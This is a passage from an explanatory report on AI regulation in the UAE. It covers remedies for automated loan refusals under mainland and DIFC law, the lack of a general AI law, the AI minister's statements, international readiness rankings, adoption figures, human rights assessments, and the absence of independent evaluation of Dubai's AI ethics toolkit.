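| Data protection law, 2021 | Federal government | Many organisations on the mainland | Little enforcement so far |
| Regulation 10, 2023 | DIFC | DIFC firms that process personal data with AI | Sanctions from the data protection commissioner |
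| Autonomous vehicle law, 2023 | Dubai | Operators of autonomous vehicles in Dubai | Penalties, and no right to operate without a licence |
| Cybercrime law, 2021 | Federal government | Everyone | Criminal penalties |

### Example: an AI system refuses a loan

The federal ethics guide gives the example of a bank that lets an AI system decide on loan applications and set the interest rate. Customers can contest the result and have a person review it, but they must first fill in a form justifying the challenge. The form helps the reviewer and discourages unfounded complaints.

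The AI Office also explains what makes an answer useful. In another of its examples, a person refused a credit card learns that the algorithm considered their credit history, age and postcode, but not why it rejected them. The office contrasts this with a US rule that requires lenders to give the main reasons, such as the applicant's length of residence. The advice is sensible, but a lender would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

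What the woman can do next depends on where the lender is based.

If her bank is on the mainland, the federal data protection law may not help her, because it excludes banking and credit data that other legislation already protects. Even if the law did cover her application, the regulations would still be missing and it would still be unclear who enforces them. The central bank has issued guidance on AI, but Modulos' *Middle East AI regulations* describes it as supervisory expectations, whereas the AI rules of Qatar's central bank are binding. The law firm Latham & Watkins likewise describes technology guidelines from the UAE's main financial regulators as non-binding. A supervisor might raise the problem with the bank, but the guidance gives her no right to an explanation or a new decision. She could still complain to the bank, and then to Sanadak, the ombudsman for banking and insurance.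 That might get an error in her file corrected, but through an ordinary banking complaint rather than a remedy under an AI rule.

If the firm is in the DIFC, the zone's own data protection law applies. It lets people object to decisions with serious consequences that software makes alone, and ask for a person to review them. There are exceptions, and the right would not apply if an employee had made the real decision with the AI system's help. If the firm wrongly refused a review, the woman could complain to the DIFC's data protection commissioner, who can impose sanctions. She would have no right to the loan itself, and the reviewer could turn her down again for a good reason.

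The DIFC customer therefore has the clearer remedy, under data protection law. The ethics guide describes good practice for both lenders, but neither customer can enforce it.

### Plans for a general AI law

By late 2026 the UAE had no general AI law, and no draft of one was publicly known. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* gives "Not at present" under its heading for forthcoming AI legislation. Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, published after the June 2026 announcement, treats a comprehensive law as one of several options, which also include sector-specific rules, guidance from regulators, and voluntary or mandatory standards. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the UAE more definitely as "actively developing a regulatory framework", but such a framework could consist largely of guidance.

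There is some domestic interest in legislation. The Federal National Council, the UAE's advisory parliament, has recommended a review of existing laws on AI and data protection, according to *UAE FNC adopts recommendations on AI*. In September 2026 the columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji argued in Al Bayan for clear rules on the responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, and for people to be able to have decisions reviewed. A week later, Al Tunaiji called in the same paper for flexible legislation that could keep up with the technology. Neither column mentions a bill, although the second is headlined "The UAE writes the law of the future". The new federal authority can propose a bill, but it also has to finish the overdue data protection rules.

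Al Olama, who chairs the authority, has shown little enthusiasm for strict regulation. Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reported that in April 2025 he said the UAE was focused on speeding up AI and did not want to get drawn into a debate about regulation versus innovation. In Gulf News' *UAE unveils world's first AI policy for national elections*, he said that strict rules had slowed innovation in the European Union, while flexible guidelines had helped the United States grow quickly. He called the UAE's approach a "balanced path" of proactive legislation and continuous innovation.

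His statements in 2026 put more weight on oversight. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, he argued that the next phase of AI would depend less on technical breakthroughs than on the institutions that govern it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. In October he told CNBC that AI companies mislead people by calling themselves "labs", because the word suggests non-profit bodies working for the public good. He said the real issue was how to hold these companies accountable, not whether the technology was dangerous.

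In the same interview, which Al Bayan reported on 8 October, he said that the UAE would not "press the brakes" on AI and that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. He also said the country already had proactive rules that kept the technology under control and ensured accountability where necessary, without restricting innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the law on the mainland. The AI-specific rules there are mostly voluntary, and the data protection law, which could hold many companies to account, still lacks the regulations it needs to work.

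The minister is more willing to call for regulation of weapons. A week after the CNBC interview was reported, Christou (2026) wrote in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* that the minister believes the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems. The federal ethics guide had already called for international cooperation to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

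## How outsiders judge the UAE's approach

Few outside assessments directly test Al Olama's claim, made to CNBC in October 2026, that the UAE's existing rules kept AI under control. International rankings measure how prepared countries are to use AI. Think tanks and business groups mostly study the UAE's investment and the speed of its government. Human rights organisations look at the courts and at people's freedom to criticise the state, and any system of appeals and audits depends on both.

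### Oxford's ranking of governments

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank the UAE 19th of 195 countries. They group 69 indicators into six pillars, each scored out of 100.

| Pillar | UAE (19th) | Saudi Arabia (15th) | Singapore (7th) |
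|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 73.00 | 92.00 | 85.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 73.77 | 62.93 | 74.46 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 93.21 | 78.30 |
| Public sector adoption | 97.27 | 88.62 | 92.50 |
| Development and diffusion | 57.34 | 54.48 | 64.15 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 57.39 | 76.42 |

Only Estonia scores higher than the UAE on public sector adoption, which covers testing AI on public problems, expanding what works and delivering services online. About 50 countries score higher than the UAE on governance, including Rwanda, Nigeria and Uzbekistan.

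The governance pillar measures whether a government has clear principles for AI, applies them in its own work and helps others to follow them. Iida and colleagues accept that soft law can serve the same goals as legislation, so the lack of a general AI law probably doesn't explain the UAE's modest score of 72.50. Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia and Slovenia have the same score, which suggests that the pillar is based partly on a few graded questions, such as whether a given policy exists.

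According to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California site, Oxford Insights based the governance and ethics scores in an earlier edition of its index on desk research and two existing indexes, which covered national governance and cybersecurity. Someone doing desk research can confirm that the UAE has published an ethics guide, but can't easily find out whether a bank follows it.

A high governance score also does not imply political freedom. China scores 91.14, higher than the United States at 82.50. Iida and colleagues say their measures capture whether governments uphold people's rights, but China's score suggests that civil liberties carry little weight in this pillar.

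Resilience is the UAE's weakest pillar, where it scores below the global average of 48. The pillar covers how a government manages the social and economic effects of AI and prepares for new risks to safety and security. Kenya ranks 68th overall but scores 70.74 on resilience. It belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and membership appears to raise a country's score. The UAE's low score is consistent with the federal guide's omission of planning for increasingly intelligent AI, though that omission alone can't explain the score.

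The UAE did better in Oxford Insights' 2024 ranking, when it led the region. *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025) gives its global rank as 13th in the headline but 12th in the text. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three pillars and measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The drop to 19th in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the government got worse. Oxford Insights also replaced the first version of its 2025 ranking, published that December, because it contained incorrect scores.

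### Stanford's ranking of AI ecosystems

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) ranked the UAE fifth of 36 countries in the 2024 edition of its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which covers areas such as research, investment, talent and infrastructure as well as policy. The UAE scored 4.56 for policy and governance, compared with 4.55 for India and 4.40 for China, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE ranks 5th in new HAI global AI Index*. Such small differences are very weak evidence of which country governs AI better.

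*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added data for 2024. The UAE then ranked eighth with 16.06 points out of 100, according to the news site Aigazine. The United States scored 78.60, but fewer than two points separated fourth place from tenth, so a minor change in the data or the weights could move the UAE several places in either direction. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

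UAE media and officials treat these rankings as proof of success. Khaleej Times' *Talent, ecosystem surge push UAE into global AI elite* states that international benchmarks "validate" the government's achievements. It cites a top-five place in the Stanford ranking and first place in the Arab world in the Oxford ranking, but the UAE holds neither position in the latest editions. The government's federal guide to adopting AI also has a section on the UAE's place in global indices. Neither ranking measures whether the Dubai toolkit or the federal ethics guide has changed how any AI system works.

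### The case for speed and coordination

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, describes the UAE's model as state-directed. Its 2026 case study attributes the country's rise as a centre for AI investment to long-term plans, sovereign wealth, a select group of national companies and a preference for fast bureaucracy. *United Arab Emirates*, a country profile by ocpl, reports that the UAE has put $148 billion into AI since 2024.

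In *Emirates of AI*, Soliman (2026) is more enthusiastic and calls the UAE "an emerging architect of the ecosystem". He is a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published his report. He may still be right about the UAE's growing capacity, but a business lobby has less reason to ask what happens to people whom AI systems treat unfairly.

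The best support for the argument that light regulation lets officials adapt is the 2026 Chandler Good Government Index, which isn't about AI. It ranks the UAE among the top ten of 133 governments. According to Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station, the country came first for flexibility in carrying out plans, second for adaptability and third for institutional coordination. A government with those strengths could plausibly revise an ethics guide faster than a parliament could amend a statute.

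The UAE government can act quickly, but it doesn't always do so to protect people. It gave itself two years to move half of its operations to agentic AI, but left the data protection law without implementing regulations for more than four years. The delay seems to reflect its priorities more than its ability.

### What high adoption proves

Supporters can also point to how widely AI is used in the UAE. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* ranks the country first by share of working-age people using AI in the second half of 2025, more than three percentage points ahead of Singapore (60.9%). The figure for the United States was 28.3%. Jassem (2026) reported in September, in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, that the UAE had since extended its lead.

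Microsoft has a financial interest in AI use in the UAE, where it has pledged to invest up to $8 billion, but the World Bank also found high adoption there. According to Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, the Bank placed the country in the top ten for ChatGPT use and praised its Falcon models and its ability to attract AI workers. Even Jarrar (2026), a sympathetic commentator, treats adoption as only one stage, arguing in *While the world watches the World Cup* that the country's next goal should be innovation of its own.

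Officials make a similar case about government. Federal bodies have reached a 97% rate of AI tool use, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches AI Readiness Index for federal entities*. Al Olama's new index will assess each body's progress in using AI. At the World Governments Summit in February 2026, leaders said they wanted to deploy AI at record speed, and officials promoted facial recognition and biometric gates that have largely removed airport queues (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026).

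These are real benefits, and stricter rules might have delayed some of them. But adoption figures don't show whether the people affected by a system's decisions are protected, which is the main purpose of an ethics code. For example, a traveller may welcome a shorter queue but have no good way to contest a false match.

### Human rights assessments

Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* gives the country 5 points out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties. The US-based organisation notes that political parties are banned and that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers. Citizens can vote only in limited elections for an advisory body, and most residents are not citizens.

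Human Rights Watch reports in *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* that in 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after the country's second-largest mass trial. It calls the convictions unfair and the sentences abusive, and describes severe restrictions on free expression, association and assembly.

These findings are about the political system rather than AI, but they matter because the Dubai and federal guidelines rely on people being able to appeal, comment and check.

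Appeals are the part of the UAE's approach most open to criticism. Suppose a border force's facial recognition system wrongly flags a traveller as suspicious. A competent officer might correct the mistake in minutes. If the officer refuses, the traveller can't enforce the federal guide, because it is voluntary. Nor can she rely on the federal data protection law, which exempts government bodies that process personal data. She could go to court, but the courts get their authority from the same rulers as the border force.

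The strongest reply is that most mistakes are ordinary ones that a well-run agency has good reason to fix. The UAE ranked second in the world for satisfaction with government services in the Chandler index. *Overview United Arab Emirates*, by Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that assesses democracy and governance, also reports high trust in state institutions but no moves toward democratisation. Trust is harder to measure, however, in a country that punishes dissent. If Dubai's electricity utility wrongly accused a customer of tampering with a meter, a good complaints desk would probably be quicker than a judge. The reply is much weaker for policing or state security, where the agency may not want to admit an error.

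Song presents the involvement of local and global "stakeholders" as a main lesson of Dubai's experience. Smart Dubai took comments from public agencies and technology companies, and wide consultation with industry probably did make the guidelines easier to apply. But Smart Dubai could not learn from it what the UAE's sharpest critics thought. A bank can safely tell an official that a guideline is impractical, while a campaign group that wanted the police to stop using facial recognition would take a much greater risk by saying so.

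External audits depend less on political freedom. An auditor can test a system for biased results in Dubai as well as in London, and companies that sell abroad may want an audit certificate. If an audit found problems in a public body's system, however, the body could keep the report to itself, because the federal guide recommends only that operators consider publishing it. Journalists or opposition politicians in a freer country might force a public body to publish the findings and act on them, but in the UAE that pressure would have to come from inside the government.

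### Why the rankings and the rights reports can both be right

Oxford Insights and Freedom House judge the UAE differently partly because they measure different things. A country can have excellent digital services without any independent check on the people who run them. Oxford Insights gives the UAE credit for putting AI into public services, while Freedom House marks it down for its lack of political rights.

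Freedom House and the Atlantic Council are partly describing the same feature of the state, because the concentrated authority that worries Freedom House allows the fast, coordinated government that the Atlantic Council describes. The managers who made Dubai's toolkit compulsory at the Roads and Transport Authority could withdraw that order as easily as they gave it, and few people outside the government could object. Leaders in this system can spread ethics rules quickly if they want to, but the rules offer little protection against the leaders themselves.

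Human Rights Watch is harsher, arguing that the UAE government has a long-term strategy to improve its reputation while preventing scrutiny of abuses. It cites the hosting of global events, not AI policy, but a good reputation in AI is also the first objective of the national AI strategy. Dubai's ethics toolkit was probably more than publicity, since at least two large Dubai agencies used it on their own projects. The criticism applies better to how officials and newspapers treat high rankings for AI adoption as evidence that the country's safeguards work.

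### Has anyone independent evaluated the toolkit?

The most favourable detailed account of the toolkit is the case study by Song, who works for the toolkit's owner, the Dubai Digital Authority. The case study carries the names of 19 United Nations bodies and programmes, but it is closer to a self-assessment than an outside endorsement. Okan Geray, who chairs the UN smart cities programme behind the series, reviewed the text. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are Song's and do not necessarily represent those of the programme's members.

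Song based the study on existing literature and voluntary written contributions. Song concludes that organisations adopted Dubai's principles "efficiently and effectively across various sectors", but the study's only figures on use are those Smart Dubai announced in 2020. Song also reports that transport staff felt the toolkit had improved their understanding of transparency and accountability. This is the nearest thing to evidence from practice, but Song doesn't describe an AI system that staff changed or withdrew as a result.

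Song offers a defence of the lack of central checks. Dubai chose to have each organisation assess its own systems, which may have made agencies more willing to admit problems. A transport official who expected a fine might well have rated compliance with every guideline as "full". Self-assessment also makes the toolkit's effect hard to establish, because the evidence stays with the organisations.

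No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of the toolkit's effects. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's 2023 study comes closest, but the school is a Dubai government institution and Digital Dubai was a partner in the study. The findings were unflattering to Digital Dubai, which makes them more credible, but the study measured how common systems for managing AI ethics were, not whether they prevented harm.

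Nobody has evaluated the federal strategy either, according to its entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025). The UAE's national contact point supplied the entry, and an OECD analyst updated it in December 2025, eight years after the government announced the strategy.
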